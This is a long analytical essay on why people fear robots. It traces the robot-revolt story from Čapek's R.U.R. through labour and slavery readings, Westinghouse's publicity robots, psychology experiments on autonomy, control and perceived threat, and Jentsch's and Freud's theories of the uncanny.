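These machines were built for publicity, and their makers presented them as marvels or comic servants. None of them could have organised a revolt or done much factory work. They also gave cartoonists and costume designers a new idea of what a robot looked like.

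The metal robot soon became a symbol of technological unemployment, the loss of jobs to machines. Cinemas were then replacing their live musicians with recorded sound. In 1931 the American Federation of Musicians ran magazine advertisements against this "canned music", declaring that the "Robot and his sponsors should be rebuked". The union portrayed the robot as a rival for its members' jobs, whereas Knuuti's review had portrayed robots as fellow workers.

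In July 1933 the *New York Times* observed that Čapek's robot had symbolised men reduced to machines, but that people now used the word for "machines raised almost to the level of humanity".

The fear of unemployment was already in the play, however. Alquist predicts unemployment in the first act, and American workers smash robots between the first act and the second. The play connects this fear to the fear of rebellion. Robots take jobs, workers attack them, people arm the robots, and the armed robots later turn on everyone. The later images mostly showed robots taking jobs and left out the rebellion.

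### Did the metal robot hide the worker?

Higbie argues that making the robot mechanical "sidestepped" the revolutionary worker, a figure that had troubled the play's first audiences. He suggests that this figure faded because labour writers had successfully rejected the picture of workers as a mindless threat, and because business had gained more power over how people imagined industrial work.

His examples do show a change in what publishers, companies and unions showed the public. A machine-tool firm advertised "Mechanical Man Power" above a picture of a robot full of gears. General Electric called its motors "slaves" in an advertisement that also promised workers higher pay. Neither advertisement gave customers a reason to think about strikes.

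Even after people began to picture robots as metal machines, they still associated them with workers. A *Labor Age* cartoon of 1926 showed the leaders of a company-run union at Westinghouse with wires connecting their heads to a control box, and a manager ready to switch off anyone who mentioned a wage increase. A 1927 cartoon in *Life* showed Ford's workers as clockwork dolls whose springs and gears needed replacing to suit a five-day week. Both cartoons used machinery to make the workers' situation clearer. When the Electrical Workers' journal praised the rebel robots in December 1929, it called them "mechanical men" but still treated them as trade unionists. As late as 1936, *The Nation* used the headline "Steel Robots that Came Alive" for an article about restless company unions in the steel industry.

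Televox, Eric Robot and the riveted helmets all appeared before the mass unemployment of the 1930s, so the Depression can't have started the change, though it may have sped it up. But people were already worried about machines taking jobs in 1927, when Olander was giving his speeches. There may also have been simpler causes. Newspapers had real machines to photograph, and metal helmets helped people in the back row tell the robots from the human characters.

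Higbie gives examples rather than counts, so his study can't show how much rarer the rebellious worker became, or when. It also can't easily separate his two reasons, because a picture of a metal robot with no worker in it would look the same whether labour writers had won the argument or business had drowned them out.

The evidence is weakest on ordinary audiences. Most of it comes from critics, editors, union officials and publicists, who had particular readers to please. The musicians' advertisements, for example, show only what the union hoped would move the public. Perlman and a few others who wrote to newspapers are the closest sources to ordinary theatregoers, and editors chose which letters to print. A Czech-language newspaper in Chicago reported that the audience there sat "breathlessly" through a performance that lasted until after midnight, but not whether they feared the robots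 or wanted them to win.

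## How much of the fear comes from slavery?

Most American critics who reviewed *R.U.R.* in the 1920s took its robots for factory workers. Several recent scholars have compared them to enslaved people instead. They argue that writers who imagine robots killing their owners are repeating slaveholders' fear of the people they owned. There is good evidence that slavery shaped how Americans pictured robots, but much less that the idea of a robot revolt came from slavery, because the best-known older stories about artificial beings don't contain a slave revolt.

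### Two versions of the claim

Slaveholders had good reason to be afraid. In 1791, enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue began a revolution that led to the independent state of Haiti. In Virginia in 1831, Nat Turner and his followers killed more than fifty white people. Many owners relied on enslaved people to cook their food and look after their children, while telling themselves that these people were content or could not plan a revolt. The managers in *R.U.R.* are in much the same position, because they depend on workers who outnumber them and who they believe want nothing.

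The literary scholar Louis Chude-Sokei treats slavery as one of several sources for the story of the machine uprising. In an essay for Glass Bead, he writes that the genre "grew directly out of" anxieties about slave reprisals, fears of colonial resistance and terror of labour insurrections. He names Mary Shelley, Herman Melville, Samuel Butler and Karel Čapek as authors who shaped it.

The strong claim is that writers would not have invented the robot revolt without slaveholders' fear of slave revolts. The weaker claim is that people had several reasons to imagine artificial beings turning on them, and that slavery influenced what Americans thought a robot should look like and do. Any resemblance between robots and slaves supports the weaker claim, but the strong one needs further evidence, such as signs that the writers had slave revolts in mind.

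### Artificial servants before *R.U.R.*

The idea that machines could replace slaves is more than two thousand years old. In *Politics*, Aristotle describes a slave as a "living possession" and compares servants to tools. A ship's pilot, for example, has a lifeless instrument in the rudder and a living one in the lookout. He then imagines tools that work by themselves, like the moving statues of Greek legend. If a shuttle could weave and a plectrum could play the lyre without anyone guiding them, he writes, "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves".

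Aristotle accepted slavery and argued that some people are slaves by nature. But he knew that masters and slaves could be enemies, and he wrote that they have no common interest where slavery rests only on law and force. The tools he imagined avoid this problem because they obey orders or even anticipate them, and he didn't consider that they might refuse.

The golem of Jewish legend is a clay figure that a learned man brings to life with sacred words. In a version that Jacob Grimm published in 1808, the golem can't speak, but it understands orders and does the housework. It also grows every day, until the household becomes afraid and its maker rubs out a letter on its forehead to turn it back into clay. One man lets his golem grow so tall that he can't reach the letter. He tells it to pull off his boots, and when it bends down he rubs out the letter, but the clay falls on him and crushes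 him. People in this story fear a servant's strength, even though the golem never disobeys.

Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) introduces deliberate revenge. Victor Frankenstein doesn't make his creature to do any work, but hopes that a new species will be grateful to him. He is disgusted by the creature and runs away. After everyone has rejected the creature, it starts killing the people Victor loves. When Victor destroys the unfinished companion he was making for it, the creature calls him a slave and says, "You are my creator, but I am your master". The creature uses the language of slavery, though it was never Victor's servant and is not fighting to be free. In 1824, George Canning, the British foreign secretary, compared a suddenly freed slave to Shelley's monster in a parliamentary debate. His speech shows that readers could apply the novel to slavery, but it isn't evidence of why Shelley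 wrote it.

Herman Melville's 1855 story *The Bell-Tower* explicitly connects an automaton with slavery. Bannadonna, an architect in Renaissance Italy, secretly builds a metal figure to slide along a groove every hour and strike the clock bell with its manacled arms. When two magistrates inspect the tower, he calls the covered figure by a man's name, then corrects himself: "him? *it*, I mean". The townspeople later suppose that he meant it as a trial model for a "new serf", an "iron slave" to himself and to humankind. On the day of the opening, he forgets the time while retouching a carving on the bell. The figure comes out at one o'clock, as he had arranged, and strikes his head, which is in its path.

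Melville published "The Bell-Tower" in 1855, six years before the American Civil War. Later that year the same magazine serialised his *Benito Cereno*, about a revolt on a slave ship, so he was thinking about slave revolts. Yet the mechanical bell-ringer doesn't rebel. It kills its maker, Bannadonna, while obeying him: "So the blind slave obeyed its blinder lord; but, in obedience, slew him". Melville's last sentence blames pride. Bannadonna had also killed a frightened workman while casting the tower's heavier state bell, which has had a flaw since that day. The authorities excused the killing, but the bell later falls and breaks at the flaw. A reader could therefore take the story as a warning about slavery, the treatment of workers or ambition.

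In June 1863, Samuel Butler, a young settler in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines* in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. He treats machines as a new kingdom of life, alongside plants and animals. In his account, machines evolve according to how useful they are to people, as living things evolve by natural selection. He predicts that as people make machines more powerful and better at regulating themselves, machines will eventually become the superior race, and humans will be to them "what the horse and the dog are to man".

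Butler expects the machines to treat people kindly, because they will need people to feed them, repair them and make new ones. People are the slaves in his letter, since more of them every day have to tend machines. The machines gain power without a revolt because people keep improving them. Only Butler calls for violence, recommending that people destroy every machine immediately. He was at least partly joking, as he also looks forward to a "fertile union between two steam engines". He developed the argument in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country whose people have destroyed their machines for fear of being overtaken.

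In another essay, written for the Berlin arts centre HKW, Chude-Sokei says Butler argued in his letter and in *Erewhon* that self-aware machines "would inevitably kill their masters". Butler makes no such prediction in the letter, and even says there that the machines would be as badly off as people, or worse, if humankind died out.

A story of slave revolt needs a worker who belongs to someone, wants to be free, and harms the owner. The table compares the older texts with *R.U.R.* on these three points.

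| Text | Does the artificial being work for an owner? | Does it harm or rule people? | Does it want to be free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle's self-working tools | Yes | No | No |
| Grimm's golem | Yes | Crushes its maker when he destroys it | No |
| *Frankenstein* | No | Kills on purpose | No, it wants company |
| *The Bell-Tower* | Yes | Kills its maker while following his schedule | No |
| Butler's letter | Yes, at first | Rules people kindly | No |
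| *R.U.R.* | Yes | Kills almost everyone | Yes |

Only *R.U.R.* has all three. Other writers may have combined them before 1920, but Shelley, Melville and Butler are the 19th-century authors Chude-Sokei himself names. If slaveholders' fear had produced the story of the robot revolt, the story would probably have appeared in the 19th century, when there were still slaveholders.

A defender of the strong form could reply that writers disguise their fears, and that a fatal accident was a safer subject than a rebellion. That may be true of Melville. But if an accident counts as a disguised revolt, almost any story about a dangerous servant would support the claim, and it is hard to imagine one that would count against it.

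### Why scholars connect robots with slaves

Some scholars who compare robots with slaves are making different arguments. Kevin LaGrandeur (2012), in *The Persistent Peril of the Artificial Slave*, focuses on how weak a master's control can be. A person with servants can do far more than he could alone, but only by giving them some of his power. In his book on artificial servants in early modern literature, LaGrandeur finds that makers feel both joy at extending their abilities and anxiety about losing their place. The golem's owner has this problem, but so would the employer of an overconfident butler, so LaGrandeur's explanation does not depend on slavery in particular. He also applies it to modern computer networks.

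Chude-Sokei's argument depends more on the history of race. Slaveholders claimed that Black people could not reason, and used them as extensions of their own will. In his essay for HKW, he places enslaved people, as their owners saw them, in "a zone between human, animal, and also machine". White people were therefore used to the idea of a humanlike worker without a mind long before engineers tried to build one. They also knew that the idea was false. In his essay for Glass Bead, he quotes the poet and critic Fred Moten, who sees Black history as proof that "objects can and do resist". In a robot revolt, too, something its owner regarded as an object turns out to have a will.

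This argument explains why an audience might find a robot revolt easy to believe. It does not show that Čapek or any other author got the idea from slavery, because people can recognise a pattern in a story that its author did not intend.

*Imagining Slaves and Robots in Literature, Film, and Popular Culture* (Hampton, 2015) compares the domestic slaves of the past with the domestic robots of the future. They are alike in that a household robot is supposed to cook and clean at any hour without pay. But people who wanted household robots could also have been thinking of paid servants. In G. K. Chesterton's story *The Invisible Man* (1911), a company advertises mechanical servants with slogans such as "A Butler Who Never Drinks". Many of Chesterton's English readers would have heard complaints about butlers, though they had no household slaves.

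In *Race in American Science Fiction*, Isiah Lavender (2011) makes the broader claim that racial difference is fundamental to how science fiction tells stories, including stories that never mention race. His approach can reveal assumptions that an author never noticed, but it can't easily show that a particular fear came from slavery, because on this view a story can be about race whether or not it mentions it.

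More specific evidence comes from American writers, who compared slaves to machines well before the word "robot" existed. Sascha Morrell (2015), in *Zombies, Robots, Race, and Modern Labour*, quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and described it as a system that "reduces man to a mere machine". Nearly a century later, in Ralph Ellison's novel *Invisible Man*, a Black war veteran calls the narrator both a "walking zombie" and a "mechanical man" because he does whatever white men tell him.

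Morrell points out that "robot" and "zombie" both became common in American English in the 1920s, and both then meant a kind of forced worker. The zombie of Haitian folklore was a corpse that a master had raised to work for him. Flesh-eating zombies only appeared in films decades later. William Seabrook introduced the Haitian zombie to many American readers in *The Magic Island* (1929), where a Haitian friend tells him that zombies are working for an American-owned sugar company. Scholars widely accept that this zombie came out of plantation slavery, yet it does not rebel. Stories that came from slavery could therefore express the fear of having to work for a master even after death, rather than the fear of rebellion.

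Morrell's examples support the weak form. She finds that American authors used mechanical men and the living dead to describe both slavery and wage labour, sometimes in the same work. She doesn't argue that slavery is the only source.

### The mechanical slave as a sales pitch

Westinghouse, the maker of Televox and Elektro, made the most explicit link between robots and slavery. In 1930 the company built a robot in the form of a Black man and named it Rastus, after a character in minstrel shows, in which white performers wore dark make-up to mock Black people. Rastus had rubber skin and wore overalls and a pail hat. According to Dustin Abnet's *The American Robot* (2020), the Westinghouse engineer Phillips Thomas showed it to professional audiences in the United States and Canada to promote the company's vacuum tubes.

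Thomas's main trick imitated the William Tell legend. He put an apple on the head of the robot, Rastus, and aimed a bow whose arrow sent out a beam of light. When the beam hit a light-sensitive cell in the robot's eyes, the cell closed a switch that lit a fuse under the apple. The apple fell off, and Rastus then bowed and mumbled a few words at the press of a button. The robot could also sweep the floor and turn lights on and off.

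The *Chicago Daily Tribune* reported that Thomas had described "new slaves" at a performance in Chicago. These were electrons, which people could buy by the billion for a nickel. The paper explained that electrons, unlike all other creations, were "all exactly alike" and dependable. This was a year into the Great Depression, when employers had reason to worry about what their human workers might do.

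General Electric had made a similar promise in 1926 when it advertised its motors as "slaves", apparently assuming that readers would like the idea of owning slaves as long as the slaves were machines. Abnet traces this promise back to 19th-century supporters of industry, who said that machines would be the new slaves and let the country live up to its democratic ideals.

Companies had little reason to remind customers of a slave revolt, and Westinghouse made Rastus almost as unlike a rebel as it could. Abnet thinks the company was troubled by growing public doubts about machines. Magazines and films at the time showed mechanical men on the rampage, and Westinghouse responded with one that obeyed a white engineer. He argues that American robots more generally let white middle- and upper-class men imagine taming other people's bodies and out-of-control machinery at the same time.

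If Abnet is right, Rastus is indirect evidence of fear, because a company doesn't need to reassure people who aren't worried. But Americans in 1930 also worried about losing their jobs to machines, and a robot that swept floors would probably not have reassured a cleaner. Rastus is therefore better evidence of what Westinghouse hoped its well-off audiences wanted than of what most Americans feared.

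Rastus was also an exception. Westinghouse built six mechanical men and women between 1927 and 1939, and the other five were white or metallic. They had names, and some smoked or told jokes. Abnet believes that their show of friendliness hid the same relationship that Rastus made obvious. Alternatively, the company may have tried a racist joke once and then dropped it. Its archivist says that the rubber skin made Rastus overheat and melt, so the company may have had a technical reason for not building another.

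In *Robotic History*, a review of Abnet's book, Michael Kramer accepts that powerful white men used robots in this way but finds the argument too uniform. He wanted more about robots as symbols of resistance, such as the robot dance that Black Americans created in the 1970s. Abnet does discuss the singer Janelle Monáe, whose songs use robots to imagine liberation. His book begins with an automaton of a Native American, exhibited in Philadelphia in 1788. Race was part of American automata from early on, but the figures did not always represent enslaved people.

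In *Shrouded Cartographies of Subordination*, Nicole Mayberry (2022) goes further than Abnet, arguing that anti-Black ideas were built into American robot stories between 1922 and 1942 and later influenced robotics research. Her examples include Rastus and Isaac Asimov's 1942 rules for his fictional robots, which she discusses together with the Black Codes, the laws that restricted Black Americans' freedom. The comparison has some force because Asimov's robots must obey people. But they must also avoid injuring anyone, a rule people would want for any powerful machine.

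### Serfs, strikers, proud makers and evolution

The word "robot" supports the strong form less than it seems to. Mayberry translates *robota* as serf labour, hard work or slave. Morrell is more exact, saying it means bound labour and comes from an older word, *rab*, which means slave. Czech serfs owed their lord unpaid work and had limited freedom, but unlike American slaves, they could not usually be sold away from their families.

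Peasants in Bohemia also revolted against forced labour in 1775, and the empress Maria Theresa then limited how much of it lords could demand. Čapek could therefore have imagined forced workers attacking their masters without reading about Haiti or Virginia. According to Higbie, Čapek's grandmother was a peasant who knew many folk tales, so he may have heard about serfdom at home, although this is only a guess.

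But serfdom had ended more than seventy years before *R.U.R.*, while strikes and revolutions were in the news as Čapek wrote. His robots behave like revolutionaries of his own time. They have a Central Committee, and their victory speech begins "Robots of the world!", much like the communist slogan "Workers of the world, unite". Čapek also gave the factory's manager a "large American desk", which Morrell takes as a reference to American capitalism. These details don't refer to the plantations of the American South.

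Slavery and class conflict are still hard to separate, because customers buy the robots outright and pay them nothing, as slaveholders did with enslaved people, yet the robots organise like a trade union. Chude-Sokei would add that plantations imposed strict routines on their workers before factories did, so some of what looks like factory discipline may have come from slavery.

In the older texts, the theme of the proud maker explains much of what slavery can't. Shelley's subtitle compares Frankenstein to Prometheus, whom the gods punished for stealing fire, and Melville compares the bell tower to the Tower of Babel. In such stories the harm falls on the maker and those close to him, whereas a slave revolt harms owners in general, including people who never built anything. Pride alone doesn't explain the scale of the killing in *R.U.R.* The play begins with a proud maker, old Rossum, but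 its robots kill every human except one, and most of the dead had nothing to do with inventing them.

Butler argued that machines will end up in charge because they improve faster than people do and people come to depend on them. His argument doesn't require pride or mistreatment. Many people who fear a robot takeover may have something like this in mind. Some employees in the Finnish study imagined robots keeping humans as servants, which is closer to what Butler's letter describes than to a slave revolt.

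### Evidence that could decide between the explanations

Each explanation implies a different way to prevent the disaster. If robots resemble slaves, freeing them or at least treating them better should help. If the problem is pride, nobody should build them. If Butler is right, kindness will make no difference. Researchers could give people the same story about a robot takeover but describe the robots as property, paid employees or an independent species. If readers found the robots much more frightening as property, that would suggest the idea of slavery adds to the fear. Such an experiment could show only what frightens readers today, not where Čapek got his plot.

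Comparing countries is less promising. Brazil abolished slavery only in 1888, yet Brazilian adults in the Hexagon survey were about as worried about robots as German adults. South Koreans were the least worried, although Korea had hereditary slavery until 1894. But Hexagon's question was not about rebellion, and Korean slavery did not have the same racial basis as slavery in the Americas.

Historians could look for the origin of the story in authors' letters and early drafts, and check whether tales of artificial servants became more violent after slave revolts or after strikes. They could also check who compared the robots to slaves when *R.U.R.* reached America. Black newspapers would be a better test than the mainstream and labour reviews that Higbie collected, because in 1922 some of their older readers could still remember slavery. If critics in those papers saw Čapek's robots as slaves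 in revolt, at least part of the play's first American audience made the connection. If they too wrote about factories and strikes, later companies and scholars may have done more to create the link with slavery.

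## Why is a machine that acts on its own alarming?

People can feel uneasy about a robot without thinking of slaves, strikers or proud inventors. Psychologists often attribute this unease to feeling less in control when a machine acts on its own. Experiments partly support this. Americans felt more threatened by robots after watching supposedly autonomous ones, but those robots could also ignore commands. German students who read about a home robot that acted on its own, but asked before playing music, liked it slightly better than one that waited for orders. People may therefore mind losing control more than they mind a machine's independence.

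### From movement to threat

The explanation has four steps:

1. A machine starts to move without anyone touching it, so people assume it has a purpose.
2. They can't tell what the purpose is, so they can't predict what the machine will do next.
3. Because they can't predict it, they feel less able to influence what happens to them.
4. They experience this loss of control as a threat.

A machine that acts on its own can be alarming because people nearby may not know what it is doing or how to stop it. For example, a visitor alone in a hospital corridor at night might see a waist-high machine leave the wall and roll towards her. It might be delivering linen, but she doesn't know whether it has detected her or would respond if she spoke. A porter's trolley would be just as heavy, but she could ask the porter to stop.

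In Gulf News' *The real reason we're afraid of robots*, the psychologist Iris Berent writes that people would be astonished to see a ball start rolling by itself, but not to see her get up from the couch and head for the refrigerator. They expect objects to move only when something touches them, and people to move because of what they know, believe and want. A robot vacuum cleaner is an object, but it moves more like a person does.

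Berent explains the fear differently. She argues that people believe deep down that mind and matter are separate, that a thinking machine frightens them because it contradicts this belief, and that they mistake their own fright for a sign that the machine is dangerous. If she is right, a robot that explained every move would still be disturbing, whereas explanations should help if people are afraid because they can't predict the robot. Berent draws on research about how people think of minds and objects, but she doesn't report an experiment with robots. She also cites the golem as a creature that rebelled, although the golem in Grimm's version never disobeys.

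Some pedestrians complain that they can't work out what a robot is for. In *Robots in the City*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to compare pictures of Seoul streets with a delivery robot, a humanoid or no robot. A woman in her thirties wrote that she couldn't predict where either robot would go, and that the humanoid made her especially uneasy because "it was hard to know its purpose and role". The researchers had told her that the humanoid patrolled the street and helped pedestrians, but knowing its job evidently didn't help her predict what it would do as she walked past.

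A robot that responds to people can also be harder to predict than one that ignores them. In Syrdal and colleagues' living-room study, the uneasy participants tended to find the polite robot less predictable, perhaps because its movements depended on theirs.

But unpredictability explains only part of the fear. Dogs move by themselves and sometimes surprise people, yet most owners are relaxed around their own dog, perhaps because they have learned to read its behavior and can usually call it back. A machine can also be frightening because its purpose is clear. Radius in *R.U.R.* says openly what he wants, and he is threatening because people may be unable to stop him.

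### Robots that can ignore commands

*Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) tested whether people find robots more threatening when they believe the robots are autonomous. Participants in the United States watched a video of robots performing various tasks. The researchers presented the robots to some participants as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as able only to follow commands.

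Participants who saw the supposedly autonomous robots rated robots in general as a greater threat to human jobs, resources and safety, and to human identity and distinctiveness. They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research.

The people in the experiment judged robots in general, a category that includes machines as limited as a welding arm. A video of a few robots changed how they saw the whole category. The experiment may therefore be better evidence of how people react to news of what robots can do than of how they would feel standing next to one.

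The researchers then examined why attitudes had become more negative, using mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another by way of a third. Rain, for example, makes commuters late partly by slowing traffic. If delays are the same on rainy days and on dry days with equally slow traffic, then traffic probably explains the effect of rain. Similarly, researchers can check how much of the difference in attitudes between two groups remains after accounting for how threatened people felt.

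Both kinds of threat helped to explain the negative attitudes and the opposition to research, but realistic threat was often the stronger mediator. One possible reason is that a robot that can disregard commands is an obvious physical danger, because it could ignore an order to stop. Seeing the robots perform tasks may also have reminded viewers of their own jobs. The idea that robots make humans less special is more abstract, and someone could find it interesting without wanting research to end.

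The mediation results are weaker evidence than the comparison between the two groups. The researchers controlled how they presented the robots, but not how threatened each person felt. Some participants may have reported more threat because they already disliked the robots. A stronger test would vary how threatening the robots seemed, for example by telling some participants that the robots were too light and slow to hurt anyone.

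### Independence or disobedience?

A more serious problem is that the "autonomous" robots differed from the others in two ways. They acted independently, and they could disregard commands. The participants may have reacted only to the possibility that a robot would refuse an order.

Asking participants how autonomous the robots seemed would not solve this problem, because disobedience itself can make a robot seem more autonomous. Harbers, Peeters and Neerincx found this in *Perceived Autonomy of Robots* (2017), along with similar effects for more complex tasks and greater physical distance. A robot that can refuse orders may also seem more capable, and Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues studied a robot's ability as a separate possible influence on both kinds of threat.

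An experiment could separate independence from disobedience by comparing four robots:

| | Always obeys | Can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **A person directs each action** | A remote-controlled cart that goes wherever its operator steers it | A remote-controlled cart that sometimes refuses to turn |
| **The robot chooses its own actions** | A delivery robot that picks its own route and stops on command | A delivery robot that picks its own route and sometimes refuses to stop |

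If independence alarms people, they should find both delivery robots more threatening than the matching carts. If disobedience alarms them, they should find the cart and the delivery robot that can refuse more threatening than the two that can't. Or people may be alarmed only when a robot is both independent and disobedient.

The reason for the refusal would probably matter too. A cart that refuses an order to run over someone's foot is safer than one that obeys. In a 2009 experiment with human–robot teams, people rated a robot as more cooperative when it made its own decisions, and they overlooked some disobedience when it served the team's goals. So the comparison would need to include refusals with and without a good reason.

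*Robocalypse?* (Stapels and Eyssel, 2021) came close to testing the effect of independence alone. The study analysed the answers of 163 German university students who had read about VIVA, a planned home robot the height of a primary-school child. VIVA doesn't disobey in either version of the story. In one, the owner comes home, says the robot's name and orders it to play an afternoon playlist. In the other, VIVA notices the owner's nod, says "Welcome home" and suggests some music, which it plays once the owner agrees.

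Students who read about the more autonomous VIVA liked it better, rating it 5.18 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.76 for the other version. They trusted it about as much as the other students did and listed about as many negative thoughts. They also reported slightly more mixed feelings, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for how readily each student took to new technology. Only 43 of the 163 students said they would like to live with VIVA, and the version they had read about made no difference.

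This is a weak test, because the students rated the autonomous VIVA only slightly more autonomous than the other one (4.55 compared with 4.18). They also found its behaviour more socially acceptable, so they may just have liked how it behaved. Playing music is also harmless, and people might react very differently to a robot that decided by itself to lock the front door. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that independence alone makes people feel threatened.

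Stapels and Eyssel also sorted the students' positive and negative thoughts about having VIVA at home. The most common worry was privacy and data security, with 143 mentions. Another 81 mentions were about losing one's own autonomy, for example by "depending on the robot", and 77 about technical trouble. Only 22 described a realistic threat, such as the "danger of becoming autonomous". Many of these students worried about control, but more often about their data or their own independence than about a robot that might turn on them.

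### Control and human uniqueness

Liebold, Ohler and Stein examined control more directly in *Stay back, clever thing!* (2019). They invited 125 people to a laboratory to interact with a virtual-reality character that the participants believed was a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. The researchers proposed that such technology threatens people in two ways. In the short term, it can make them worry about their physical safety, which depends on how much control they have over the situation. It can also challenge their belief that humans are unique.

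They tested this with path analysis, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each part of a proposed chain of causes is connected to the next. Situational control and attitudes to human uniqueness both predicted how threatened participants felt, and those who felt more threatened were also more averse to the system.

The two concerns resemble realistic and identity threats but differ from them. Situational control is about what might happen during an encounter, whereas a realistic threat can also be the loss of a job years later. A warehouse worker might feel completely in control of a robot and still expect it to replace her.

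These results are correlations, so they can't show that a loss of control caused the feeling of threat. Disliking the system may have made people feel less in control of it. The task could also have affected the results, since many people would feel exposed even if a human psychologist assessed their personality. A virtual character can't hit anyone, so participants may have been reacting to an impression of danger that a real robot would strengthen or remove.

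### How robots can make people want hierarchy

A loss of control may also affect what people want from society. According to the theory of compensatory control, people who feel they have lost control look for order elsewhere. A strict hierarchy provides order by making clear who is in charge and what everyone has to do. *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* (Dolan, 2026) describes three experiments in which Feng Yu of Wuhan University and four colleagues applied this theory to robots.

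In the first experiment, 270 Chinese participants read one of two articles. "Robots: Replacing Human Labor?" described how robots might take over people's jobs, while "Robots: Just a Fad?" played down the danger. Those who read the more threatening article reported less personal control, and people who felt less control preferred hierarchy more strongly.

The second experiment tested whether control was responsible. Four hundred participants each read one of the same articles. Half then wrote about a time when they had a lot of control over a situation, and the other half wrote about an everyday routine. The threatening article increased the preference for hierarchy only among those who had written about a routine. This is better evidence than the first experiment's, because the researchers changed people's sense of control instead of just measuring it.

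In the third experiment, 458 participants watched videos of robots. Some saw robots move boxes, open doors and hold conversations, and others saw robots struggle with the same tasks. They then read an essay, made up by the researchers, that described either a society with strong laws for dealing with AI or one that was unprepared. The capable robots made people want more hierarchy only if they had read about the unprepared society.

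In these experiments, people lose their sense of control because robots threaten them. This reverses part of the four-step explanation, in which people feel threatened because they have lost control. Both could be true, since a frightened person may feel helpless, and feeling helpless may make the robot more frightening.

The experiments also didn't test machine autonomy, since the articles were about jobs and the videos were about competence. A factory could replace its workers with robot arms that only follow a fixed path, and those workers would still lose control over their lives.

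Yu also notes that participants may have been thinking of AI in general as well as robots. He adds that the effect might be different in Western countries, because all the participants were Chinese and he describes their culture as relatively accepting of unequal hierarchies. The researchers measured preferences immediately after a short exercise, so the results are weak evidence that robots will make people support a more unequal society.

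### Does giving people control reduce fear?

If losing control makes people afraid, giving them more control should reduce their fear. Researchers could test this by having a robot approach people in a laboratory, giving a random half of them a working stop button, and comparing the two groups' fear, but the available evidence is less direct.

*Attitudes Toward Robots as Equipment and Coworkers* reports an experiment with 969 American participants. They said they preferred equipment that was partly or wholly operated by humans, which fits a wish for control, but they showed no such preference for robot coworkers.

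An Austrian experiment came closer to testing human supervision. Its 92 participants watched a video of a worker and a robot arm assembling a mixer and imagined that they were the worker. In one version, the worker decided the order of the steps and the robot waited for commands. In the other, the robot decided the order and told the worker what to do, and the worker could only veto its decisions.

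On one questionnaire, participants rated the robot that took charge somewhat less favourably than the robot that waited (an average of 3.37 compared with 2.88, on a scale from 1 to 8 where higher scores are less favourable). Scores on the three parts of the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale did not differ significantly between the two robots. But people who saw the robot as more autonomous tended to feel less in control (a correlation of −.42). Among those who felt little control, people who saw the robot as more autonomous also tended to have more negative attitudes.

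This suggests that control affects whether people mind a robot's independence. But the researchers measured how much control people felt rather than assigning it, so other differences between participants could explain the result. The robot that took charge also gave orders, and people may dislike taking orders from a machine even if it is predictable and safe. Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2025), in *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe human autonomy and agency as core values essential to well-being. On that view, a worker could object to losing control without expecting any harm.

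Like a stop button, the veto in the Austrian video lets a person prevent an action but not choose one. It evidently didn't give everyone a strong sense of control. But nobody watched a version without a veto, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it helped. People may feel in charge only if they can choose what a robot does as well as stop it.

Feeling in control is also different from having control. Research on stress suggests that merely believing they have control can make people calmer. A disconnected stop button might therefore reduce fear without making the robot any safer. A supervisor watching twenty robots at once could have the same effect if the public doesn't know how many there are. But an excellent automatic brake won't reassure a pedestrian who doesn't know it is there.

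Yu argues that reliable regulation of robots would prevent some of the psychological harm. His third experiment partly supports this, because people who read about a well-prepared society didn't want more hierarchy after seeing capable robots. But the essay they read was invented, so the result shows the effect of believing that the rules are good. The experiment also measured the wish for hierarchy rather than fear, and people could lose that wish and still be afraid of robots.

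A robot that explains its actions, for example by saying "I am turning left," becomes easier to predict, but a person in its way may still be unable to stop it. An experiment could give some people explanations, others a stop button, and others both or neither. If explanations reduced fear as much as the button did, unpredictability would probably be the main problem. If only the button reduced fear, people would mainly need the power to intervene. If neither did, Berent's idea that a thinking machine is disturbing in itself would look more plausible.

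## Why do human looks and an apparent mind disturb people?

A robot can disturb people even if they could switch it off and don't expect it to hurt them. A well-known explanation is the uncanny valley, the hypothesis that things that look almost human cause more unease than things that look less human or fully human. In several studies, people worried more about robots that could pass for humans than about machine-like robots. Results for robots that seem to have a mind are less consistent, partly because some researchers asked how eerie a machine felt and others asked how much harm it might do.

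### Doubt about whether something is alive

In *On the Psychology of the Uncanny*, the German psychiatrist Ernst Jentsch (1906) thought that people get an uncanny feeling when they can't work out what they are dealing with. The German word for "uncanny", *unheimlich*, suggests that someone does not feel at home. Jentsch believed the effect is especially strong when people doubt whether something that looks alive really is, or whether a lifeless object might be alive.

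One of Jentsch's examples is a traveller who sits down on a tree trunk in an ancient forest. The trunk starts to move, because it is a giant snake. The traveller feels terror for as long as he doesn't know what is moving. Once he knows it is a snake, he is afraid of being hurt, which Jentsch considered a different feeling.

Waxworks have a similar effect, because in dim light visitors may struggle to tell a figure from a person. Jentsch noticed that some sensitive people stay uneasy even after they have decided that the figure is wax. This is a problem for his theory, which attributes the unease to doubt. He suggested that finer details revive the doubt when people look again, or that people remember the first shock.

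Figures that move are more disturbing. He wrote that a small doll that opens and closes its eyes bothers hardly anyone, but a life-size machine that dances or blows a trumpet easily makes people uneasy. He thought the effect grew stronger as the mechanism became more refined and the figure looked more human.

Sigmund Freud, in *The Uncanny* (1919), called this account incomplete, because many new and puzzling things don't frighten anyone. He argued that people find something uncanny when it brings back something long familiar that they had hidden from themselves. His main example was E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sand-Man*, in which a student falls in love with Olympia, a clockwork doll he takes for a professor's daughter. Jentsch had praised Hoffmann for leaving readers unsure whether a character was a person or an automaton. Freud thought the story was eerie mainly because of the Sand-Man,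 who tears out children's eyes, rather than Olympia. He connected the fear of losing one's eyes with a repressed fear of castration.

At most, Freud showed that this story would still be eerie without the doll. A reader could agree with him and still dislike being alone with a life-size automaton. His theory is also hard to test, because researchers can't easily check whether someone who dislikes an android has a repressed fear. Jentsch's theory makes the clearer prediction that the unease should fade once people know what they are looking at.

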